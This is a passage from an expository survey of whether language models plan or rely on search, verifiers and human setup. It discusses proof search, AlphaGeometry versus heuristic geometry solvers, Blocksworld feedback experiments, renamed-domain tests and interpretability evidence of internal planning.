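The difference probably arises because a proof can be checked in pieces. In one successful run, the checker certified separate intermediate results at the 5th, 7th, 10th and 11th iterations, while a check of the whole proof would have failed until the end. Checking the pieces separately reduces the search needed for the same reason as in the earlier task with five parts. However, the proof has to be divided into useful pieces, and the search system relies on the model for much of that.

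Having a search system mattered more than which one was used. LEAP, another system using Claude Opus 4.8, solved 64.7% of PutnamBench, only 6.5 percentage points below *ProofEvolve*. The gap was wider on a set of olympiad problems, where LEAP solved 36.7% and *ProofEvolve* solved 53.3%.

*MLEvolve* (2026) reports a smaller effect in machine-learning competitions. Replacing its search method with a standard tree search reduced the number of competitions in which it earned a medal from 18 of 22 (81.8%) to 15 (68.2%). Removing its memory of earlier attempts had the same effect. Both changes left a search in place, so the experiment compares a good search procedure with a plainer one.

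Search seems to matter most when the model rarely gets a complete answer right in one attempt but a checker can detect progress towards one. Plain sampling is a reasonable alternative when a few hundred or a few thousand complete answers from the model usually include a good one. This pattern is tentative because the evidence for it comes from different tasks, models and budgets.

### Geometry without the language model

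In school geometry, a proof often depends on adding a point that the question doesn't mention. For example, to prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, one can add the midpoint of the base and draw a line to it from the top. This makes two triangles whose sides match, so their angles match too. In AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, a language model trained on synthetic geometry problems proposes extra points, and a symbolic engine works out what follows from the diagram.

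*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the language model with two much simpler methods of adding points. One picks constructions at random. The other, HAGeo, favors points with useful properties, such as the midpoint of two points that also lies on an existing circle. It finds these points by calculating coordinates. The next table shows the number of problems solved on a standard set of 30 from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and on a larger set of 409.

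| Source of the extra points | IMO set (30) | Larger set (409) |
|---|---|---|
| None, symbolic engine only | 15 | Not tested |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | 24 | 177 |
| Random choice | 25 | 204 |
| HAGeo's heuristics | 28 | 263 |

AlphaGeometry's developers announced 25 solutions, but Duan and colleagues found an error in one of the proofs. With or without that proof, random points did about as well as the language model on the smaller set and better on the larger one. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, likewise says HAGeo reaches gold-medal level with a purely heuristic strategy.

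Duan and colleagues replaced the symbolic engine as well as the proposer, so their result is only partial evidence that the proposer is replaceable. Their engine was about twenty times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and could make some deductions that the older one couldn't. Each attempt had a time limit, so a faster engine could complete more of them. A clean test would pair AlphaGeometry's model with the new engine, or random points with the old one. The nearest available comparison comes from AlphaGeometry's developers, whose hand-written rules solved only 18 of the 30 problems with the old engine. Duan and colleagues attribute that score to the rules being too rigid.

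So a system can reach this level in geometry without a language model, but the model may still have contributed to AlphaGeometry's results, and better models may contribute more. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 54% for its predecessor. According to Duan and colleagues, it also solves all 30 problems in the standard set, two more than HAGeo. But AlphaGeometry2 had a better search and an improved engine as well as a stronger model, so its score doesn't show how much the model contributed either.

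Random proposals can work in geometry because the engine does far more than VAL. It derives new facts and builds the proof, and it solves half of the smaller set without any proposals. The proposer only has to supply a few helpful points, and useless extra points don't invalidate the proof. In Blocksworld, a useless action added at random will often make the whole plan fail. The geometry result therefore doesn't show that random proposals would be enough in a loop with an ordinary plan validator.

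Guidance still helped with harder problems. On problems of middling difficulty in the larger set, random choice solved 18% and HAGeo 41%. With four times as many attempts, random choice raised its total from 204 problems solved to 218, still well below the 263 that HAGeo solved with the original number of attempts. HAGeo's advantage came from the knowledge of the people who wrote its rules.

### Whoever sets up the problem

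People also affect the result when they decide what form an answer may take. In the uncertainty inequality, one of the nine problems that Gideoni and colleagues studied, the aim is to find the smallest possible upper bound on an unknown constant. Each suitable function that a program finds gives such a bound. In the standard formulation, a program defines the function by choosing only three numbers. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods also reached 0.3521.

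Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation. They allowed the programs to vary seven numbers instead of three, and rescaled the functions to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three search methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times the one AlphaEvolve had made within the old formulation. Restricting the answers made the results worse. When they capped the radius of each packed circle at 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514.

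Comparing search methods on this problem in the standard formulation could not reveal any difference between them, because they had all reached the best score the formulation seemed to allow. People had set that limit by choosing the three numbers before any model proposed anything.

Advice in the prompt is another human contribution. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre and smaller ones at the edges. ShinkaEvolve found its best-known packing in all three runs with these hints, and in one of three with a minimal prompt. Three runs are too few to measure the effect precisely. But the hints made both simple methods do worse, perhaps because whoever wrote them had ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes in mind. If one system in a comparison has better hints, readers could therefore mistake its programmers' knowledge for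 an advantage of its search procedure.

In planning, the author of the domain file has similar power. Suppose we replace the four actions of Blocksworld with a single kind of move that takes a clear block and puts it on the table or on another clear block. With three blocks, there are nine possible moves, because each block has three possible destinations. The problem with C on A now has a three-step solution: move C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. It is the only one of the 729 possible three-step sequences that works. A program can convert it into a six-step plan in the original domain by replacing each move with the two hand actions it stands for.

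The random typist, producing a page a second, would now need about twelve minutes on average instead of thirteen months. The typist is no better at choosing actions, and the verifier still only accepts or rejects. The person who rewrote the rules removed almost all of the search by using the knowledge that once a hand is holding a block, the only useful next action is to put it somewhere.

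## When the verifier's feedback shapes the next proposal

Whoever writes the rules can narrow the search before a run begins. The verifier may narrow it further during the run, because its feedback on one plan can change which plans the model proposes next. When that happens, the number of rejected plans no longer measures the verifier's contribution.

### Filtering and steering

Let xₜ be the candidate in round t and fₜ the verifier's response to it. The history before round t is

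hₜ = (x₁, f₁, …, xₜ₋₁, fₜ₋₁).

In *filtering*, the proposal distribution is the same in every round:

P(xₜ = x | problem, hₜ) = q(x | problem).

The verifier decides which candidate leaves the loop, but it has no effect on what the model writes. In *steering*, the proposal distribution depends on the history, including the verifier's responses:

P(xₜ = x | problem, hₜ) = q(x | problem, hₜ).

The history also contains the model's failed candidates, and their presence alone may lead the model to propose something different. To find out whether the verifier's feedback affects the next proposal, a researcher has to keep the earlier candidates fixed, change the feedback, and see whether the next proposal changes.

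Let pₜ be the chance that round t succeeds after all the earlier rounds have failed. The loop then succeeds within k rounds with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

If the chance p that a proposal succeeds stays at 5%, at least one of five proposals succeeds 23% of the time. If each criticism doubles that chance for the next proposal, the figure rises to 92%. If each criticism misleads the model and halves the chance, it falls to 9%, so feedback that shapes the next proposal can also be worse than no feedback.

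### What a verdict can convey

Suppose the loop allows 15 rounds and stops at the first "yes". Bare verdicts then distinguish 16 outcomes (success in one of the 15 rounds, or in none), which is log₂ 16 = 4 bits for the whole run. Fifteen independent yes-or-no answers could distinguish 32,768 possibilities, but here every verdict before the last one is "no".

If the verifier reports only that the last plan was wrong, someone could write all the backprompts in advance and have the model produce 15 candidates with no verifier present. Checking the candidates afterwards and returning the first one that works would give the same result as the live loop. The repeated "no" may well change what the model writes next, but the verifier only filters candidates that the model would have written anyway.

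More detailed feedback can convey much more information. Kambhampati and colleagues rank a critic's possible responses from "No, try again" to naming one error, naming all the errors, and suggesting an alternative plan or part of one. If a plan has 20 steps and each action has three preconditions, naming the failed step and the missing precondition identifies one of 60 possibilities and conveys up to 5.9 bits per round. In a 15-round loop, 14 such messages can influence a later proposal, and together they convey up to about 83 bits. A blind guesser needed only 36.5 bits of search to solve the invented 20-step problem used earlier, so the messages could convey a complete solution.

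But this is only their capacity. A message carries the full 5.9 bits only if all 60 errors are equally likely, and a model that keeps failing at the same step gets less. VAL also reports what went wrong in the candidate, not how to solve the problem. Everything it reports follows from the candidate and the rules in the prompt, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from it. The feedback helps a model that hasn't simulated its own plan correctly, but only if the model uses it.

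### When a critic becomes a planner

The random typist shows how much of the search each kind of feedback can replace. Suppose the typist in the three-block problem follows a fixed rule for using the verifier's criticism and starts a new page whenever a plan can be carried out but misses the goal. The table gives the average number of pages until one passes.

| The verifier returns | The typist's rule | Average pages | Time at a page a second |
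|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | Start a new page | 34 million | 13 months |
| The first impossible step | Redraw that step and keep the rest | 10,500 | 3 hours |
| That step and a list of the actions possible there | Pick one from the list at random and keep the rest | 1,350 | 23 minutes |
| The correct action for the first wrong step | Copy it in and keep the rest | 7 | 7 seconds |

The verifier removes nearly 12 of the typist's 25 bits of search by naming the first impossible step, although neither has reasoned about how to reach the goal. Listing the possible actions removes another three bits. The verifier still needs no plan to do this, because it only looks up which preconditions hold.

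A critic that names the correct action, such as putting C on the table instead of on B, must already have found a way to build the tower from there or have a stored solution. The proposer only has to copy the action. By the search test, the critic or whoever supplied its solution did nearly all the planning.

A critic that repairs part of a plan falls between these cases. For example, it might detect that A isn't clear and suggest unstacking C first. That suggestion requires means-end inference about a small part of the problem, even if the repair later interferes with another subgoal, so the critic is a partial planner. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this, since they suggest building "constructive" critics from partial planners. A loop with a strong enough critic of this kind resembles a classical planner with a language model attached.

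Many published systems fall along this range. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) gives the model VAL's detailed report, which includes a section called "Plan Repair Advice". This advice usually states a fact to make true, such as "A is clear", and leaves the choice of action to the model. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) goes further, using a program to find the first incorrect step in the model's written reasoning and an oracle to supply the correct output for that step.

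### Whether models use the criticism

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether the content of criticism matters. They ran GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains, with a sound verifier and up to 15 rounds. Two of the domains were the two versions of Blocksworld. The others were the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and graph coloring, in which no two linked points may share a color. The prompts with feedback included every earlier attempt. For comparison, they also sent GPT-4 the original prompt 15 or 25 times and let the verifier pick out any correct answer.

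| Domain | One attempt | Bare verdict | First error | All errors | 15 fresh samples | 25 fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | Not tested | 28% | 42% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

Stechly and colleagues see "very little difference" between the levels of feedback and attribute the gains largely to having enough guesses and a sound verifier. That fits three of the domains but not ordinary Blocksworld, where feedback naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, while even 25 fresh samples reached only 72%. With 100 problems, a 27-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4 did use the criticism in Blocksworld, so the verifier's feedback was shaping its plans there.

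Listing all the errors did no better than naming only the first, perhaps because later errors in a plan often follow from the first one. In the bad four-step plan, the hand can't stack A on B at step 4 because it failed to pick up A at step 3, so fixing step 3 removes both errors.

The results for Mystery Blocksworld show most clearly that a model may not use all the information in the verifier's feedback. Changing the names doesn't reduce the number of bits in the verifier's messages, but it makes them harder to act on. "A is not clear" suggests a fix to anyone familiar with blocks, but a reader told that "succumb" requires "pain object" must trace which action makes that fact true before knowing what to change. GPT-4 could have worked this out from the rules in the prompt, but evidently didn't.

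Newer models may use criticism better. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) tested feedback on a planning task in which an agent must visit three goals on a grid in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move has a 30% chance of slipping sideways. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, writes rules for choosing moves, and the same rules must work on many different grids. A checking program then computes the worst-case probability of meeting each requirement.

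When a list fails, the feedback includes those probabilities, the situations where runs most often go wrong, the rule responsible and the immediate risk of each move. It never identifies the best move. In one case, the agent had a 0.187 probability of avoiding the obstacle, below the required 0.7. The feedback showed that one rule allowed a move that could make the agent slip into the obstacle, and the model added a condition to exclude risky moves.

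On grids with randomly placed obstacles, the rule lists written with feedback met every requirement on 91.3% of the test grids. Lists from independent restarts, which also used about 56 calls to the model, did so on 77.0%, barely more than the 76.2% from a single call without feedback. Arya and colleagues contrast this with the results of Stechly and colleagues and point out that their own verifier returns quantities. A probability, unlike a list of errors, shows the model how far a rule list falls short. But the model and the task were also different, so the quantities may not explain the difference in results.

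A separate program also did some of the revising in that experiment. In both conditions, it took the best rule lists, tried small edits and kept those that improved the results. On grids with regular layouts, feedback without this program reached 71.8%, restarts with it reached 75.0%, and feedback with it reached 89.4%. The rules could also refer to whether a move brings the agent closer to its next goal along a shortest path. The system calculates this, so some of the route-finding happens outside the model regardless of the feedback.

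*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tests which parts of a criticism help in a simpler task. Ray and Goyal used 50 small text adventures, each of which takes two correct commands to win, and allowed two small models up to four attempts. In one game, a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open, so the second command wasn't possible. When the feedback was only that a command wasn't possible, the models won 28% and 16% of the games. Adding the exact location of the error and the rejected command raised this to 36% and 18%. When the feedback also listed up to 12 possible commands, the models won 72% and 58%.

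The list of possible commands helped far more than the location of the error. Like the typist's list of possible actions, it rules out impossible commands but doesn't show which of the others leads to the goal. The verifier therefore did part of the search, and the model still had to choose among the remaining commands. These games are so small that little search remains beyond choosing from 12 commands, so the effect may be weaker in longer plans.

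### Learning from a record of past attempts

A verifier can also guide new proposals through a record of many earlier results. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (De Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) studies the design of mimetic operators, which are sets of coefficients that a computer uses to approximate derivatives while preserving laws such as conservation of energy. The language model proposes the structure of an operator, a program calculates the coefficients, and a verifier tests the result. The table shows how many proposals the verifier accepted from each source.

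| Source of proposals | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 32 of 240 (13.3%) |
| Language models without a record of past results | 20 of 120 (16.7%) |
| Conventional statistical model | 57 of 240 (23.8%) |
| Language models shown only the structures of past designs | 32 of 120 (26.7%) |
| Search rule written with expert knowledge | 120 of 240 (50.0%) |
| Language models shown the full measurements | 66 of 120 (55.0%) |

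Without the record, the language models didn't beat random choice by more than luck could explain. With full measurements, their success probability was 3.3 times as high, which cut the effective search size from 6 to about 1.8 and saved 1.7 bits. So most of the models' contribution depended on the verifier's earlier results. But the record alone wasn't enough, since the conventional statistical model did much worse, although de Curtò and de Zarzà deliberately kept that model simple. The experts' rule shows that knowledge supplied in advance can help about as much as feedback.

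The models sometimes got a chance to revise a failed proposal after receiving a diagnosis. The verifier accepted 20 of 42 revised proposals and 25 of 55 fresh ones, nearly equal rates, so the benefit didn't come from fixing individual failures. For 638 proposals, the program could find no coefficients but could identify the conflict, and 637 of these broke the same condition on how the parts of the operator fit together. Changing one detail seldom removes a flaw like that because it affects the whole structure. In Blocksworld, by contrast, moving one block out of the way can rescue a plan.

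De Curtò and de Zarzà say their feedback comparison is "not fully causal" because they scheduled the models and their roles separately for each condition. Acceptable designs were more common when the models saw measurements, but the best single operator came from the models that saw only structures.

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) looked at programming cases where a model's first five programs were all wrong, so filtering them could not yield a correct one. Writing new programs using the evidence from checking the first five solved 15.4% of these cases with one model, Gemma, and 3.3% with another, Qwen. Extra samples alone might have solved some of them, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of the feedback.

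### Noisy verifiers

A verifier that makes mistakes can lead a loop away from good answers. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 check its own graph colorings, its score fell from 16% on a single attempt to 2%. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings, so a loop that relies on such a checker often discards a right answer and goes on to a wrong one.

In program search, verifier errors often come from scoring each program on a random sample of test cases. In *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, Li (2026) analyzes a loop in which a language model edits a program, the verifier scores the old and new versions on a fresh sample, and the loop keeps whichever scores higher. The loop continues after the first "yes", and each verdict decides which program the model edits next, so even yes-or-no verdicts can steer the search. Over 150 rounds, they can convey up to 150 bits.

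Under idealized assumptions, the chance of finding the loop at program x after a long run is

π(x) = e^(β·f(x)) · π₀(x) / Z.

Here π₀(x) is the chance that the loop would be at program x if it kept every edit, f(x) is the program's true quality, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how strongly selection favors quality, and it gets smaller as the scores get noisier. β grows roughly with the square root of the number of test cases, so doubling it takes about four times as many test cases.

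The formula separates the model's contribution, π₀, from the verifier's, e^(β·f). Suppose the model alone would be at a worse program ten times as often as at a better one. Selection then makes the better program more likely than the worse one only if β times the difference in quality exceeds ln 10, about 2.3.

Li recorded predictions from this formula before running the searches. In the searches for rules for packing items into bins, those that edited existing programs achieved 62–88% of the predicted improvement, and those that wrote new programs achieved 109–119%. The predictions also failed in a separate test on improving prompts. The formula is useful for thinking about the two contributions, but it doesn't yet measure them reliably.

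Li also compared the bin-packing searches with picking the best of many fresh programs, using the same number of evaluations. The search did better when the instruction asked for "an improved or alternative version", but fresh programs did better when it asked for a rewrite. The gaps were small and each condition had only six runs, but the results fit the explanation that keeping the better program steers the model only to the extent that the model builds on it.

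### Does selection create or only sift?

Li notes that the same formula appears in population genetics, with random mutation in place of the language model. Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether natural selection creates adaptations or only filters them, and their arguments also apply to the loop.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober imagines a class that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission test explains why everyone in the room can read that well. It doesn't explain why any particular child can, because the children learned to read elsewhere. In Sober's view, natural selection likewise explains the makeup of a population but not why an individual has its traits. Like the admission test, a filtering verifier explains why the loop returns only working plans, but not why the model wrote the particular steps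 in a plan.

Karen Neander replied in *Pruning the Tree of Life* (1995) that this overlooks cumulative selection. An eye needs many changes, each building on earlier ones. Selection spreads the early changes through a population, which makes the later ones far more likely to arise in a creature that already has the early ones. Selection therefore helps explain how the eye came about as well as why it survived. Steering gives the verifier a similar role, because each of its responses affects which candidates the model writes later.

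John Beatty, a historian and philosopher of biology, argued in *The Creativity of Natural Selection?* (2016) that calling natural selection creative means claiming both that it initiates evolutionary change and that it is responsible for the variation it acts on. A verifier whose feedback shapes the next proposal partly fits the second claim but not the first, since nothing happens in the loop until the model proposes something.

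Selection also deserves more credit in biology than a verifier does in most loops. Mutations don't arise because an organism needs them, so selection has to account for nearly all of the fit between an eye and its use. But a language model reads the goal and the criticism, and can write a plan that suits both. Some early critics of Darwin believed that new forms arose in large jumps, which would mean that selection did little except remove the failures. Similarly, the more a model improves a plan in one step, the less of the improvement comes from accumulated selection.

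### Clever Hans

Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, gave his answers by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that questioners made a tiny involuntary movement when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped when he saw it. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong.

The cue was therefore only a stop signal. If the answer is a number from 1 to 16, the moment of stopping conveys 4 bits, which is the whole answer and as much as all the verdicts in a 15-round loop convey. VAL's "yes" is also a stop signal, so an automatic verifier can produce the same effect without ever hinting at a solution. This happens when the proposer can run through all the candidates, such as 80 meeting times, but it can't happen within 15 rounds when there are millions of candidates and few of them work.

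Human prompters can convey far more than a verifier, and Kambhampati's group credits them with the planning when they do. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati asks whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or merely tell the model to try again. He and his colleagues keep people out of the repeated prompting, partly so that they don't end up doing the planning and partly because it would take too much of their time.

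In the three-block problem, a hint that names one of the 18 actions carries about 4.2 bits. Six such hints carry 25 bits, as much as the typist's entire search. A helpful person could easily give that many in a short conversation without meaning to solve the puzzle. But hints don't always replace the search. If a teacher tells a student to look at step 3 again, the student may still have to find the solution.

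To tell whether the hints or the model produced a plan, one can give the same hints to a proposer that can't plan, such as the random typist. If the typist succeeds about as quickly as the model, the hints contained the answer. When the hints give the correct action each time, the typist needs about seven pages, so a model's success with such hints would be poor evidence that it plans. When they identify only the first error, the typist needs about 10,500 pages for three blocks, while GPT-4 solved 87 of 100 Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds. VAL's criticism helped GPT-4 considerably, but most of the solution must have come from the model.

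## Whether the model plans before it proposes

When a plan comes mostly from the model, the model may have recalled it or worked it out. We can't tell which from the success probability p, because p measures only how often good plans appear.

### Where a good proposal can come from

A model that solves the Sussman anomaly, the three-block problem with C on A, on its first attempt may have stored the plan. The problem has been a standard example for about half a century, so its solution is very probably in the training data, and the model could return it much as the lookup table did.

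The model may instead follow a rule of thumb, such as putting every block on the table and then building the tower from the bottom up. Someone following this rule has to keep track of which blocks are on top, but never has to compare one course of action with another.

The model may instead use means-end inference, moving C because the hand can't lift A until A is clear. It could also try out sequences of moves and check where they lead.

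All of these methods would give a p close to 1 on this one problem, but their results would differ if the problem changed. A stored plan is useless for a new problem, and a rule of thumb can fail when the rules of the domain change. Reasoning from preconditions and effects should work in both cases, although it may be slow and error-prone. A model can also mix these methods, as people do when they work out a rule once and then apply it without thinking.

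### The case for retrieval in 2023

The argument that models retrieve their plans rests largely on experiments with GPT-4 and its predecessors. Valmeekam and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 without a verifier produced valid plans in about 12% of cases on average. In Blocksworld, with one worked example in the prompt, it solved 34.3% of 600 problems. It solved 4.3% when misleading words replaced the names of the actions and facts, and 2% when random strings replaced them. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved one of the 600 problems with misleading names and none with random strings.

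Renaming the actions makes no difference to a classical planner. If it ruins a model's performance, the argument goes, the model must have been using the names to find something familiar. Other results suggested the same. GPT-4's score in Blocksworld fell from 34.3% to 12.5% when the prompt used PDDL instead of English. When the researchers changed the example plan in the prompt, InstructGPT-3 did worse on problems it had already solved, which they took as a sign of pattern matching. After they trained GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with solutions, it solved only about 20% of new ones.

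But unfamiliar names make reasoning harder too, and one wrong step can make the whole plan fail. If each step of a ten-step plan is right 95% of the time, the whole plan is right about 60% of the time. At 80% per step, that falls to about 11%. A fairly modest loss of accuracy at each step could therefore look like a complete collapse.

One result suggests that GPT-4 could do a little of this reasoning. When the prompt asked it to write out the state before and after each action, its score with misleading names rose from 4.3% to 9%. So the 2023 results show that GPT-4 depended heavily on familiar names, but they don't show that it only retrieved.

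### Disguised names and newer models

The scores are very different now. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave several models 360 newly generated PDDL problems from eight competition domains. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked the results. They also made a disguised version of each problem by replacing the names with random strings. They compared the models with LAMA, a strong classical planner, and in a 2026 revision with two other planners. The table shows how many problems each model and planner solved.

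| Solver | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | Unaffected |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | Unaffected |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |

Random names had cut GPT-4's score in Blocksworld by about 94%. In this test, they cut GPT-5's total by about a quarter and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with random names in four of the eight domains. In Blocksworld, it solved 28 of 45 problems, up from 21. With only one attempt per problem, some of that improvement is probably luck.

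The comparison doesn't mean that language models are as practical as planners for such problems, because LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while the models need far more computing power.

Stored plans can't explain most of these results, because the problems were new and some had hundreds of blocks, far too many for a table to cover. Some of the models' valid plans were more than 500 steps long. To have a 50% chance of getting 500 steps right, a model must average no more than about one mistake per 700 steps.

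Rules of thumb could explain a good deal more. In Blocksworld, putting all the blocks on the table and rebuilding produces very long plans without requiring any real choices. In the Spanner domain, an agent collects spanners on its way to a gate, where it uses them to tighten nuts. With ordinary names, GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner problems and LAMA only 15, but picking up every spanner along the way is enough to solve them. Disguising the names doesn't rule out this explanation. In the written reasoning that Corrêa and colleagues examined, the model recognized four of the eight domains despite the random names, and could then have applied what it knew about them.

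Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, is a better test of search because the player can't pull a box back out of a corner. GPT-5 solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems with ordinary names and 7 with disguised names, compared with 21 for LAMA. Seven is not many, and some of the problems are small, but neither stored plans nor a simple rule seems likely to account for all seven solutions.

These scores come from a single proposal, whatever method the models used to produce it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's first plan was correct, a verifier in a loop would have had nothing to reject. Any search for that plan took place while the model was working on its answer or earlier, in training.

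### Legal moves and useful moves

Studies of smaller models suggest that a model can learn which actions are possible without learning which ones lead to a goal. Belcamino and colleagues observed this in their 1.7-billion-parameter model, which failed every problem in two unfamiliar domains. Its plans there seldom broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

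The same study shows that a model's knowledge can depend closely on notation. Belcamino and colleagues trained one version on plans without the usual step labels, parentheses and end marker. The actions were the same, but its success rate in Blocksworld was 4%, compared with 90% for the ordinary version. Another version, trained and tested with arbitrary names that changed from one problem to the next, reached 100% in Blocksworld but fell from 98% to zero in the Maintenance domain. Scores also moved erratically during training, so the figures for single domains deserve some caution. But if a model worked only from preconditions and effects, its scores shouldn't vary this much with notation.

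In *A Close Look at World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. One version learned from a classical planner's plans, and the other from random walks, in which a program picked legal actions at random and treated the final position as the goal. Both solved nearly all new problems of the same size. The next table shows their results on problems with more blocks.

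| Blocks | Random walks: fully legal plans | Random walks: goal reached | Planner's plans: fully legal plans | Planner's plans: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 72% | 0% | 64% | 59% |
| 7 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 31% |
| 8 | 55% | 0% | 23% | 14% |
| 9 | 51% | 0% | 16% | 6% |
| 10 | 58% | 0% | 10% | 6% |

The version trained on random walks often wrote legal plans for larger problems, but none of these plans reached the goal. This may be partly because the walks were short and often doubled back. When Emami and colleagues used walks that never returned to an earlier position, the model reached the goal in 53% of problems with six blocks, but in none with ten.

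The version trained on a planner's plans did better, but its score also fell to 6% with ten blocks. If it had learned to put all the blocks on the table and rebuild, it should have done about as well with ten blocks as with five, unless it tracked the blocks' positions incorrectly. It had probably learned something that only worked for small problems.

The distinction between legal and useful moves also appears in questions about planning. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some ask whether an action is possible now or what it would change. Others ask whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts every successful plan must make true at some point. In the three-block problem, every successful plan must make "A is clear" true, because the hand can't put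 A on B without first clearing A.

Huang and colleagues fitted statistical models to the answers and found that two separate abilities explained them best. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂).

Here θᵢ₁ and θᵢ₂ are the model's two abilities, bⱼ₁ and bⱼ₂ are how much of each the question requires, and σ turns a difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the two numbers multiply, a strength in one ability can't make up for a weakness in the other. A model with 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other gets the question right 9% of the time.

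One ability, mostly concerning the immediate effects of actions, improved with larger models and longer written reasoning. The other, concerning what can be reached and what every plan must pass through, hardly improved. Huang and colleagues also had the models keep files of positions to explore, positions already visited and dead ends, much as a search program would. For seven of the eight models that could use this setup properly, overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary written reasoning.

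These studies used fairly small models, so the results may not hold for the largest ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal in about two thirds of the competition problems, so either larger models are better at judging where actions lead, or they can solve many problems with rules of thumb and without that ability.

### Looking for a plan inside the model

Researchers can also look for planning in the numbers that a model computes as it writes. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

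The researchers found internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit" before the model wrote the first word of its line. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, suited to a different last word. They also inserted activity for a new word, either "rabbit" or "green", in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. So in these cases the model represented a last word in advance and wrote the line to lead to it. But the researchers found such activity in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed it in the rest.

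*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses this kind of evidence to define unwritten planning. A model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it both to write that word or idea (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Backward planning is close to means-end inference, because the model chooses the earlier words for the sake of the later one.

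Hanna and Ameisen found a simple case of planning in a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen-3 model. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". They found internal activity for "accountant" at that point, and when they switched it off, the model became less likely to write "an".

Rhyming couplets gave weaker evidence of planning. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, the models used it about 40% of the time, but the rest of the line didn't lead up to it any better than the original line did. The models represented the line's ending to some extent, but mostly didn't choose the earlier words to fit it.

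Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, showed that information can be present inside a model without affecting what it writes. They trained a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the rhyming word from a model's internal state at the line break. The probe worked for the largest models in all three families they tested. Then they replaced that internal state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the lines switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, because these models still relied on the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* reports that steering the internal state of many models can change a later rhyme or the answer to a question, so this influence isn't unique to Claude.

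Probes are even harder to interpret when nobody tests the effect of changing the internal state. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its later numbers, but the model isn't planning anything. The same difficulty affects signs that a model considers alternatives. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found that models keep information about correct continuations they don't use, on tasks that included finding paths. This might show that a model weighs several routes before choosing, but *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that such a signal could also come from stored facts about the environment, or from a probe that has learned to reconstruct the alternatives.

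The evidence so far on planning with actions comes mostly from probes. Emami and colleagues probed their Blocksworld model's internal state and could tell almost perfectly whether the next action was legal. They could also tell whether the hand was empty, but not reliably which block was on which. So the model seems to represent part of the state of the world. They didn't test whether it uses this information to choose actions.

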